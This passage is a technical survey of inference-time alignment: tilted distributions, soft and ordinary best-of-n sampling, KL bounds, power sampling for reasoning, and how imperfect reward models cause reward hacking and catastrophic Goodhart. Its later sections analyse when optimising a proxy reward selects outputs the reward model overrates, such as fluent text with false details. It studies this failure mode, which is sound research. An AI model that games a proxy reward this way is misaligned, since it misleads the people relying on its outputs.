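In the sigmoid version, a whole-number λ can be read as the number of independent judges who must all prefer an output to the reference for it to count as good. But the system has only one reward model. Setting λ = 3 cubes that model's estimate, which treats it as three independent judgments, even on outputs where it is wrong. In practice, λ has to be chosen by testing on held-out data.

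The other weak point is the assumption that the two scores are independent evidence. Multiplying the channel model by the language model is exact because they describe different parts of a joint probability. A reward model, however, scores the same response as the base model, and the people who trained it presumably marked down garbled or irrelevant text, to which the base model also assigns low probability. Adding log π_ref and r̂ as two pieces of evidence about quality therefore counts fluency and relevance twice.

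Bayes' rule doesn't require the prior and the reward to be independent, since p(G = 1 | x, y) can depend on fluency in any way. But the posterior only gives the probability of each output among good draws from the base model. Someone who knew p(G = 1 | x, y) exactly and wanted the best output would pick the one with the highest value and ignore the prior. The prior is useful for selection because r̂ is only an estimate, and a very low base-model probability may be a sign that the estimate is unreliable. That is an empirical claim about reward models and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

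A designer who wants outputs that are good in several ways needs an independence assumption. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues assume that judgments on different properties are independent given the prompt and response, so their probabilities can be multiplied. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and prefer a second response to the reference 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Adding the raw rewards gives the two responses equal scores. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.45, which favors the response that does well on both properties.

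### Sampling, maximising and ignoring the prior

Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it, which helps distinguish three operations that look alike. A system can sample from the tilted distribution, return the most probable output under it (the one with the highest log π_ref + λ r̂), or ignore the prior and return the output with the highest r̂. The table compares the first two for the four-output example.

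| λ | Chance of A when sampling | Chance of B | Chance of D | Expected true reward when sampling | Highest combined score | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.638 | A | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.681 | B | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.698 | B | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.537 | B | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.321 | D | 0 |

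The output with the highest combined score switches abruptly from A to B when λ exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, and from B to D when λ exceeds ln 30, about 3.4. Sampling shifts gradually, so at λ = 3 more than a third of samples are D, although B is still the most probable output. As λ grows, both operations approach the third operation, which always returns D.

Taking the maximum looks better here over a wide range of λ, but that depends on the most probable outputs being decent, as they are in this example. It can perform very badly when the most probable text is poor, as often happens in translation.

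Neither exact operation is practical for a real language model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains that generating even one token from the tilted distribution requires a sum over every possible way of finishing the response, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Systems therefore have to work with a limited number of complete samples.

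### Soft best-of-n as an approximate sampler

Verdun and colleagues introduced soft best-of-n in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). It draws n responses from the base model and picks response i with probability

exp(λ r̂(x, y_i)) / Σ_j exp(λ r̂(x, y_j))

(Their λ is a temperature, the inverse of the λ used here.) This is a form of importance resampling, which approximates a target distribution by sampling from another distribution and choosing among the samples, each weighted by its target probability divided by its sampling probability. Here the target is π_λ and the samples come from π_ref, so the weight π_λ/π_ref is proportional to exp(λ r̂). The prior cancels because it has already determined how often each response appears among the samples.

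With n = 1 or λ = 0, the method reproduces the base model. With n fixed, it approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. With λ fixed, it approaches the tilted distribution as n grows. Verdun and colleagues bound the remaining error by

KL(π_λ ‖ π_n,λ) ≤ log(1 + V/n)

where π_n,λ is the distribution of selected responses and V is the variance of exp(λ r̂) under the base model, divided by its squared mean. The error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, and they show that this rate can't be improved in general.

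V can be large, however. In the four-output example it is 0.46 at λ = 1 and 14.4 at λ = 3, so getting the same bound at λ = 3 takes about 32 times as many samples. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound becomes sinh²(λ/2)/n. For large λ this is about exp(λ)/(4n), so n must grow exponentially with λ to keep the bound constant.

A sampler can only return a response it has drawn. At λ = 3 the tilted distribution gives D a probability of 0.38, but a batch of 10 contains D less than 10% of the time. Soft best-of-10 therefore returns D in only about 8% of cases, and its expected true reward is about 0.77, compared with 0.537 for exact sampling. The poor approximation improves the outputs because the tilted distribution gives too much weight to the reward model's mistake. More samples would bring the system closer to that distribution.

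### Counting the prior twice

The cancellation of the prior is easy to miss. A programmer who sees π_ref in the formula for the tilted distribution might include it in the resampling weight too. If the candidates come from π_ref and the weight is π_ref^a exp(λ r̂), the selected responses approach a distribution proportional to

π_ref × π_ref^a exp(λ r̂) = π_ref^(1+a) exp(λ r̂)

With a = 1, the system samples from a target that squares the base model's probabilities. In the example with λ = 1, this cuts D's share from 4.9% to 0.1% but raises A's from 39% to 59%, and the expected true reward falls from 0.681 to 0.658. At λ = 3, the same mistake raises the expected true reward from 0.537 to 0.818, because D is very improbable under the base model. Extra weight on the prior can therefore be sensible when the reward is unreliable. Adding it by accident is risky because λ then has a different effect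 from the one the designer intended.

The correct weight depends on how the system draws its candidates. In the general formula from Pandey and colleagues, a candidate drawn from a distribution q gets the weight π_ref exp(λ r̂)/q. If a system samples candidates at a temperature below 1 but weights them by exp(λ r̂) alone, the distribution of its outputs approaches one proportional to q exp(λ r̂), so the sharpened model q replaces π_ref as the prior.

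Reranking by log π_ref + λ r̂ differs slightly because it can count the prior twice. With a short list, an improbable response rarely gets onto the list, and the log π_ref term lowers its score when it does. If the list is long enough to contain every plausible response, how often each one appears no longer matters, so the prior counts only once.

### When the most probable output is a bad one

The extra factor π_ref^a is equivalent to a reward of a × log π_ref, so it helps only if log-probability is a reasonable measure of quality. For translation, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested this by finding the translation to which a model gave the highest probability. Beam search can miss it. But adding words can only lower a translation's probability, so an exact search can discard any partial translation that already scores below a finished one. They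 ran this search on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English-German model:

| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time, always the most probable | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and better model, it was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. Ordinary translation systems worked because their search usually failed to find the most probable translation.

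Much of this happens because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, which shrinks as the text gets longer. If a model gives each word of a particular 20-word translation a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.012. An empty output is more probable if the model gives even a 2% chance to stopping at once. Random sampling would rarely return the empty output, because nearly all the probability is spread over longer translations, but choosing the most probable output would return it every time. Raising the probabilities to a power above 1 has a similar effect, because it increases the most probable text's advantage over the others.

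Dividing the log-probability by the length is a common correction. On a subset of the sentences, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 that a beam of 10 achieved without the correction. Exact search also scored 37.0 when Stahlberg and Byrne limited it to translations of the same length as the beam's output. This suggests that log-probability ranks translations of equal length reasonably well, and that most of the loss in BLEU comes from comparing translations of different lengths.

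### Sharpened likelihoods in reasoning tasks

More recent work found that log-probability can be a useful score for mathematics and science questions. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), by Karan and Du, samples from the power distribution, which is proportional to π_ref^α with α above 1. This is the double-counted prior with α = 1 + a and no reward term. The method uses no training or outside reward, and its accuracy with a single answer per question matched and sometimes exceeded that of a model trained by reinforcement learning. It was slow because it repeatedly regenerated parts of each answer. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), by Ji and colleagues, reports similar accuracy in less than a tenth of the time.

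Sharpening helps when correct answers tend to be more probable than incorrect ones. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes this precise with a gap δ(α), which measures how much higher the log-probability of correct answers is than that of incorrect ones under the current power distribution. If δ(α) is the difference between the two averages and P(α) is the chance of a correct answer, differentiating gives

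P′(α) = P(α) (1 − P(α)) δ(α)

A small increase in α therefore raises accuracy when the gap is positive and lowers it when the gap is negative. A positive gap is plausible in mathematics, where an arithmetic slip is usually an improbable next step. It is less plausible for preferences between summaries, where Stiennon and colleagues found that log-probability predicted them no better than chance.

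Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether the power distribution itself explains these gains. They compared Power-SMC, a sampler that develops many partial answers in parallel and is meant to approach π_ref⁴, with simpler methods that use the same probabilities. These are their accuracies on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

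| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B instruct | Phi-3.5-mini instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Best-of-n, total log-probability | 62.6% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-n, log-probability per token | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-n with resampling | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |

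The resampling variant keeps the 4 most probable of 16 partial answers after every 64 tokens and copies them to refill the batch. It comes within 1 point of Power-SMC on all three models, which supports Talwar and colleagues' view that these samplers work mainly by keeping probable text. Plain best-of-n scores about 3 points lower than Power-SMC on two of the models, so selecting among finished answers recovers only part of the gain. For the base model, most of the improvement comes from lowering the temperature. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, selection by log-probability made little difference, and the resampling variant did worse than ordinary sampling on both instruct models.

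They also fine-tuned the models towards π_ref⁴ to test a closer approximation. The Qwen instruct model improved to 78.4% on MATH500 and from 35.9% to 41.0% on GPQA, the best results in the study. Phi reached only 43.6% on MATH500, below Power-SMC. The Qwen base model collapsed into very short answers, as expected from the translation results. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the samplers avoid this collapse because they never reach their target distribution.

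Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, are more optimistic about the target. They run several chains at different levels of sharpening and let them exchange answers, so that the sharpest chain is less likely to get stuck on a plausible wrong one. They also fix a flaw in an earlier sampler that let answers get shorter but not longer. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B scored 83.9% with ordinary sampling, 82.2% with the earlier single-chain method and 88.0% with theirs. Running the same number of chains without exchanges and keeping the answer from the chain with the highest log-probability gave 86.0%, about half of the gain over ordinary sampling.

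These results are compatible with those of Talwar and colleagues if accurate sharpening needs a model that already produces answers of sensible length. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction training teaches a model to do this, though Phi's weak result shows that such training isn't enough by itself.

### Likelihoods from a larger model

The model that scores the candidates can differ from the one that generates them. In *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, Chegini and Feizi (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write solutions and chose among them by their log-probability per token under a 32-billion-parameter model. When they chose among complete solutions, accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 55.8% to 52.6% as the number of candidates grew.

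The same score worked much better during generation. The small model generated several 50-token continuations, the large model's score was used to select one, and the small model continued from there. Accuracy on MATH rose from 60.4% with 8 candidates per step to 68.2% with 32. Chegini and Feizi attribute the difference to timing, since scoring can't repair solutions that all went wrong early.

Chunks of equal length also avoid a length bias in the score. When Chegini and Feizi split solutions into natural reasoning steps, longer steps scored higher even after division by length. Total log-probability favors short texts, but the average favored long steps, perhaps because the earlier words in a step make the later ones easier to predict.

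They did better still by subtracting the small model's log-probability from the large model's. With the Qwen models, this matched or beat using the large model's score alone in all 15 combinations of benchmark and number of candidates, and it raised MATH accuracy with 32 candidates from 68.2% to 69.6%. They attribute this to the difference favoring continuations to which the large model adds information. Apart from the division by length, this difference is also the log importance weight for candidates drawn from the small model when the target is the large one. The subtraction removes the small model's preferences from the score, since they have already determined which candidates appear.

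## What best-of-n sampling does to the base model's distribution

Soft best-of-n approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. In that limit, the scale of the reward has no effect, n is the only parameter left to choose, and a short calculation gives the exact output distribution.

### The density of the selected output

Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh sample from the base model scores no higher than y. This is y's reward quantile, so an output with F = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the base model produces. Suppose for now that rewards are continuous, so that two samples never tie. Best-of-n returns y when one of the n draws is y and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n draws can be the winner, which gives the density

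π_n(y | x) = n F(y)^(n−1) π_ref(y | x)

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives the best-of-n distribution as the base model's distribution multiplied by n F^(n−1), where F is an output's reward percentile expressed as a fraction. With n = 8, the highest-scoring outputs become 8 times as likely, an output at the 90th percentile 3.8 times as likely, and an output at the median one-sixteenth as likely. Outputs below about the 74th percentile become less likely.

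The reward enters the density only through F, so only the ranking of outputs matters. Doubling every score, or applying any other function that preserves their order, leaves the selected output unchanged. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) therefore argues against judging a reward model by its squared error, since rescaling the scores changes that error without changing which output is selected.

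Unlike best-of-n, the tilted distribution depends on the size of the rewards. If the reward model in the four-output example gave D, the fluent output with false details, a score of 10 instead of 3, best-of-n would return D exactly as often as before, because D already ranked first. Under the tilted distribution with λ = 1, D's share would jump from 5% to 98%. Ignoring size makes best-of-n robust to this kind of error, but it also discards useful information, since a lead of 0.01 points counts the same as a lead of 5.

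### The win rate under the proxy reward

The density also gives the win rate against the base model when outputs are compared by their reward model scores. A selected output at quantile u beats a fresh base sample with probability u, so the win rate is the mean quantile of the best of n draws. That quantile has density n u^(n−1), so its mean is n/(n+1).

A simpler argument gives the same answer. Suppose we draw n + 1 samples, give n of them to best-of-n, and keep one as the opponent. Each sample is equally likely to score highest, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n+1). The proxy win rate is therefore 67% for n = 2, 89% for n = 8 and 98.5% for n = 64, whatever the prompt, base model or reward model. A reward model that scored outputs at random would produce the same figures, so a high proxy win rate is not evidence that selection helped.

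### No output becomes more than n times as likely

Since F is at most 1, the density is at most n times the base density. This bound doesn't require continuous rewards, because the expected number of copies of y among n draws is n π_ref(y | x), and the chance of drawing at least one copy can't be larger than that. The same reasoning applies to any set of outputs and to any rule that returns one of the n draws.

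Best-of-n sampling makes an output at most n times as likely as it is under the base model, so outputs that the base model rarely produces stay rare when n is small, however much the reward model overrates them. If the base model reveals a confidential detail in one response per million, best-of-16 does so in at most 16 per million. The tilted distribution has no such limit unless the rewards are bounded.

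The bound grows in direct proportion to n, so the protection weakens as n increases. For a flaw that occurs in 1% of base samples and that the reward model always prefers, the bound is 8% at n = 8 and 64% at n = 64, and it reaches 100% at n = 100. The actual frequency is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 7.7% at n = 8 and 47% at n = 64, so the bound is close to the actual frequency for small n. Rare flaws can also add up. If a reward model overrates a hundred different kinds of bad response, each with a base probability of 0.01%, together they are as dangerous as one flaw at 1%.

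Best-of-n sampling can multiply an output's probability by at most n, but it can reduce that probability almost to zero. If the reward model scores a good kind of response too low, best-of-n will almost never select it when n is large.

### The KL formula

The KL divergence from the base model is the average of log [n F(y)^(n−1)] over selected outputs, or

log n + (n − 1) E[log F(y)]

The quantile of the selected output is the largest of n independent uniform numbers, so it falls below u with probability uⁿ. The average of its logarithm is −1/n, and the divergence is

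KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives a KL divergence from the base model of 1.20 nats for n = 8, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Doubling n adds less than 0.7 nats, so moving far from the base model takes many samples. A divergence of 10 nats would need about 60,000.

Expected reward also grows slowly with n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the improvement is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, provided the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under that model. Roughly, sub-Gaussian tails mean that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution. Since the divergence grows with log n, the improvement can grow no faster than the square root of log n.

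### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Several groups, including Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that it is an upper bound, because a language model's outputs are discrete and the same output can be sampled more than once.

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n can overestimate the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base model. A simple example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, because that is the divergence of always returning the good output. The formula already gives 1.20 nats at n = 8 and grows without limit.

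To get the exact distribution, let F⁻(y) be the probability that a base sample scores strictly lower than y, and assume that no two different outputs have the same reward. Best-of-n returns y when all n draws score at most as high as y but not all of them score strictly lower, so

π_n(y | x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

To see why the divergence must shrink, suppose the base model draws a uniform random number u and returns the output whose interval of quantiles contains u. The KL formula is exact for u. Converting u into an output discards its position within the interval, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence (the data processing inequality). Mroueh uses this inequality to extend the bound to every f-divergence, a family that includes KL. For the chi-squared divergence, another member, the bound is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which grows roughly as n/2, whereas the KL bound grows as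 log n.

Beirami and colleagues also bound the size of the error. The formula exceeds the true divergence by at most

2n(n − 1) Σ_y π_ref(y | x)²

The sum is the chance that two independent samples are identical, so the whole expression is four times the expected number of identical pairs in the batch. If no output has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. Long answers usually meet this condition. With δ at one in a billion and n = 1,000, the error is at most 0.002 nats.

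The formula's error becomes large when n times the probability of the highest-scoring output is well above 1, and then grows at least as fast as the logarithm of that product. This can happen with short factual answers. In a test with Google's Gemma 9B IT, Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was loose even at n of about 20 for low-entropy prompts, such as a question about the capital of France. They chose these prompts by hand to illustrate the effect, so the test doesn't show how common the problem is.

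As a remedy they propose an estimate that needs only the base probability ε of the returned output:

(1 − ε)ⁿ [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

When nε is small, this expression is close to the old formula, and when nε is large, it is close to log(1/ε), the divergence of always returning that one output. Its average is conjectured never to be below the true divergence, which has not been proved, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests produced no exception.

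Researchers often plot reward or win rate against KL divergence from the base model. Those who used the formula to compute best-of-n's divergence either overstated it or got it exactly right, so the method's actual trade-off is no worse than their plots suggest.

### The four-output example in full

From lowest to highest proxy reward, the outputs are C, A, B and D, with base probabilities 0.09, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.01. The cumulative probabilities F are 0.09, 0.69, 0.99 and 1. For n = 8, best-of-n returns B with probability 0.99⁸ − 0.69⁸ = 0.871 and D with probability 1 − 0.99⁸ = 0.077. The table omits C because best-of-n almost never returns it once n reaches 4.

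| n | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of D | Expected true reward | Actual KL | log n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.579 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.227 | 0.734 | 0.039 | 0.774 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.051 | 0.871 | 0.077 | 0.810 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.003 | 0.849 | 0.149 | 0.765 | 1.27 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.000 | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.473 | 2.13 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 0.000 | 0.076 | 0.924 | 0.069 | 4.08 | 4.55 |

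The expected true reward is highest at n = 8. Up to that point, extra samples mostly replace A, the bland summary, with B, the precise one. By n = 16 there is hardly any A left, and further samples replace B with D. From n = 44 onwards, the expected true reward is lower than that of a single random draw. The expected proxy reward rises steadily, from 1.23 at n = 1 to 2.92 at n = 256.

The KL formula overestimates the divergence throughout because samples from a model with only four outputs often repeat. At n = 8 it gives 1.20 nats, but the actual divergence is 0.96, and Beirami and colleagues' proposed estimate averages 0.99. Always returning D has a divergence of 4.61 nats, so the actual divergence can't exceed that for any n, but the formula does from n = 271 onward.

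### How close best-of-n is to the tilted distribution

With continuous rewards, the best-of-n density is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) exp((n − 1) log F(y))

Best-of-n is therefore a tilted distribution, with log F as the reward and a selection strength of n − 1. Log F is nearly flat at the top, rising by only 0.009 from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th, which is why no output can become more than n times as likely as it was under the base model.

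*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that best-of-n sampling gives the same distribution as tilting by the reward model's own scores if and only if those scores are a constant plus a positive multiple of log F. This requires the scores to have a fixed maximum and an exponential tail below it, a shape that Bradley-Terry training would produce only by accident.

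Away from this special case, the two distributions can be close in KL and still differ in quality. In the four-output example, a tilted distribution with λ of about 2.3 has the same divergence from the base model as best-of-8:

| | Best-of-8 | Tilted, λ ≈ 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the base model | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Expected proxy reward | 2.03 | 2.08 |
| Chance of D | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Expected true reward | 0.81 | 0.65 |

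The tilted distribution has the higher expected proxy reward because it maximizes that quantity at any given divergence. It achieves this by returning D almost three times as often.

A lemma in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) limits how far best-of-n can be from the tilted distribution. If a method's KL divergence from the base model is no greater than the tilted distribution's, and its expected reward is lower by ε, then its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most λε. Here that bound is about 0.13 nats, which is small but still allows a large difference in how often the user sees false details.

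Yang and colleagues prove that the two methods become equivalent for very long outputs, under strong assumptions. The proof assumes that tokens are independent of each other, that the reward is a sum of scores for each token, and that n grows as exp(mδ), where m is the number of tokens and δ is the KL divergence allowed per token. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relax the independence assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, and they let the reward add up scores for adjacent contexts.

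It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. An answer of 100 tokens with 0.1 nats allowed per token would need e¹⁰, or about 22,000, samples. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the divergence per token goes to zero, but the total divergence could still grow with length. Many qualities that people want, such as a correct final answer, also can't be expressed as a sum of local scores.

### Nearly the best win rate for a given KL

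Gui and colleagues compare best-of-n with a different optimum. They ask which distribution has the highest win rate against the base model at a fixed KL divergence. The win rate is the average of F over the selected outputs, so this is the same problem that led to the tilted distribution, with F in place of the reward. The solution is

π_ref(y | x) exp(c F(y)) / Z

where a larger c allows a larger divergence. For continuous rewards, its win rate is 1/(1 − e⁻ᶜ) − 1/c.

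At n = 2, best-of-n has a divergence of 0.19 nats and a win rate of 66.7%, while the optimal distribution with the same divergence reaches 67.6%. This gap is the largest for any n, and by n = 8 it is below 0.1 percentage points. The gap is small because best-of-n tilts by log F and the optimum tilts by F, and log F is almost equal to F − 1 near the top of the ranking, where most selected outputs lie.

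This result is strong on its own terms, but it measures change from the base model by KL divergence, which is only a proxy for unwanted changes in the text. In experiments with fine-tuned models, Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length that the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect.

It also leaves out how much computation is needed. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat, which samples until a response reaches a reward threshold. If a base sample clears the threshold with probability w, the method needs 1/w samples on average and returns a random draw from the top fraction w of outputs, which makes it a form of quantilizer. For continuous rewards, its win rate against the base model is 1 − w/2 and its KL divergence from the base model is log(1/w).

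Rewind-and-repeat matches the 88.9% win rate of best-of-8 with only 4.5 samples on average, but its divergence is 1.50 nats instead of 1.20. A designer who mainly wants a high proxy reward from a limited computing budget might reasonably prefer it, although they would have to set the threshold separately for each prompt.

### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues get even closer to the optimum by making the number of samples random. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that there is always at least one sample, and runs best-of-n with the result. The selected output's quantile falls below u with probability u exp(−μ(1 − u)), and differentiating gives the density

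(1 + μu) exp(μ(u − 1))

The analysis of Best-of-Poisson assumes that proxy rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base model. This barely restricts the results for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, which depend only on the ranking, because replacing each score with its quantile makes the rewards uniform and keeps their order. But the target distribution is then tilted by these quantiles instead of the raw scores. Best-of-Poisson therefore approximates the optimum for win rate, which can be far from the distribution tilted by the raw scores.

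Khalaf and colleagues find numerically that, at equal expected proxy reward, Best-of-Poisson's divergence from the base model exceeds the optimal divergence by at most 0.007 nats for any μ. Ordinary best-of-n is already close to optimal by this measure, with an excess of about 0.02 nats for n between 2 and 4 and about 0.007 at n = 8. Best-of-Poisson needs 8.9 samples on average to match the win rate of best-of-8, so it reduces divergence very slightly for about 11% more computation.

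The more useful feature is probably that μ can take any positive value, while n must be a whole number. Soft best-of-n also allows fine adjustment, but it has two settings to tune instead of one.

### Win rates under the proxy and the true reward

Gui and colleagues prove their result for whichever reward ranks the samples. In their theory this is the true reward, but in a working system it is the reward model, so what best-of-n nearly maximises is the rate at which the reward model prefers its outputs. Sriraman and Block keep the two win rates apart by defining one under r* and one under r̂, with ties counting as half a win. For the four-output example they are:

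| n | Limit n/(n+1) | Win rate under the proxy reward | Win rate under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 74.4% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 91.4% | 44.9% |
| 256 | 99.6% | 98.3% | 6.9% |

The proxy win rate stays below n/(n+1) because repeated outputs cause ties. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n+1) is an upper limit in the discrete case too.

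The reward model in this example is accurate by ordinary standards. It misorders only about 2% of random pairs of base samples, those in which exactly one sample is D. At n = 256, it scores the selected output higher than a fresh base sample in 98% of comparisons, while the true reward is higher for the selected output in 7%.

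## Why an imperfect reward model can make more samples harmful

In the four-output example, one overrated output, D, makes best-of-n worse than a single random draw once n is large enough. But extra samples often improve the result, even though almost every reward model overrates the outputs it selects. Whether they help depends on how the errors are distributed, especially on which outputs have the largest errors.

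### The winner's curse

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and usually both contribute. The top candidate's error is therefore positive on average, even if errors average zero across all the base model's outputs. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much.

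Because of the winner's curse, the selected output's score overestimates its true quality. Selection is harmful when the true reward of the selected output falls as the number of samples n grows, which the winner's curse alone doesn't cause.

To see what harm requires, let g(u) be the average true reward of outputs at quantile u of the proxy reward. Best-of-n selects quantiles with density n u^(n−1), so with continuous scores the expected true reward of the selected output is

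∫₀¹ g(u) n u^(n−1) du

A larger n shifts selection towards higher quantiles of the reward model's score. More samples can therefore lower the expected true reward only if g falls somewhere, meaning that over some range of scores, higher-scoring outputs are worse on average.

### Independent normal errors

The simplest model of an imperfect reward is r̂ = r* + e, where the true reward r* and the error e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. If their variances are v_r and v_e, the expected true reward of an output with score r̂ is

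E[r* | r̂] = ρ r̂, where ρ = v_r / (v_r + v_e)

This is a rising straight line, so g rises everywhere. The selected output's expected true reward is ρ times its expected proxy reward, whatever the value of n. With both variances equal to 1, ρ is one half:

| n | Proxy reward of the winner | True reward of the winner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
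| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Both the overstatement and the true reward grow without limit as more samples are drawn. A much worse reward model slows the gain but doesn't reverse it. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of the true reward, ρ falls to 0.1 and the gain from 64 samples is 0.74 instead of 1.66. The candidate with the highest score is still the best choice, because it also has the highest expected true reward.

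A higher score always shifts the odds towards higher true rewards if the error is independent of the true reward and has a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. Normal, logistic and Laplace errors all have log-concave densities. The true reward doesn't have to be normal.

### Independent errors with heavy tails

Now keep the independence but let the error have heavy tails, so that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose half of all outputs are good (r* = 1) and half are bad (r* = 0). If h is the density of the error, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an output with score s is good:

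P(good | s) = h(s − 1) / [h(s − 1) + h(s)]

With a normal error of variance 1, the odds are exp(s − 0.5), so a higher score is always better evidence. With a Cauchy error, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + e²), the evidence fades as the score grows:

| Score | P(good), normal error | P(good), Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50.5% |

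An output needs an error of 99 to score 100 if it is good and an error of 100 if it is bad, and under the Cauchy distribution these are almost equally likely. Such high scores aren't rare, since about one draw in 30 scores above 10 and one in 300 scores above 100. Best-of-n therefore picks good outputs more often at first, then drifts back towards the 50% rate of a single draw. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme choice that keeps the algebra short, but the limit is the same for a bounded true reward with any smooth error density that falls more slowly than exponentially.

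How heavy the error's tail is relative to the true goal's matters more than how heavy it is by itself. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises earlier work comparing the two tails. When the goal had the heavier tail, strong optimisation of the proxy remained useful. As the error's tail became heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation first became useless and then harmful, so that more of it lowered the expected goal.

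In 2024 Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso named the heavy-tailed failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. According to Khalaf and colleagues, the 2024 paper showed that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can still end in reward hacking when the mismatch between the two rewards is heavy-tailed.

The KL penalty can fail because a small divergence from the base model can still allow a large gain in proxy reward. Suppose the chance that a base sample scores above t is 1/t², so that one output in 10¹² scores above a million. Take a model that returns such an output once in a thousand prompts and otherwise behaves exactly like the base model. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.02 nats, but its average proxy reward is at least 1,000 points higher. If the high scores are nearly all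 error, its true reward has hardly changed. If the base model's scores were normally distributed, such a small divergence would allow only a small gain in proxy reward.

Best-of-n can't produce that model with any realistic number of samples, because it makes no output more than n times as likely as before, and here the factor would have to be a billion. Sub-Weibull rewards have tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to a scale factor. For these rewards, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds the expected reward under best-of-n by a term of order (log n)^(1/θ) and concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart.

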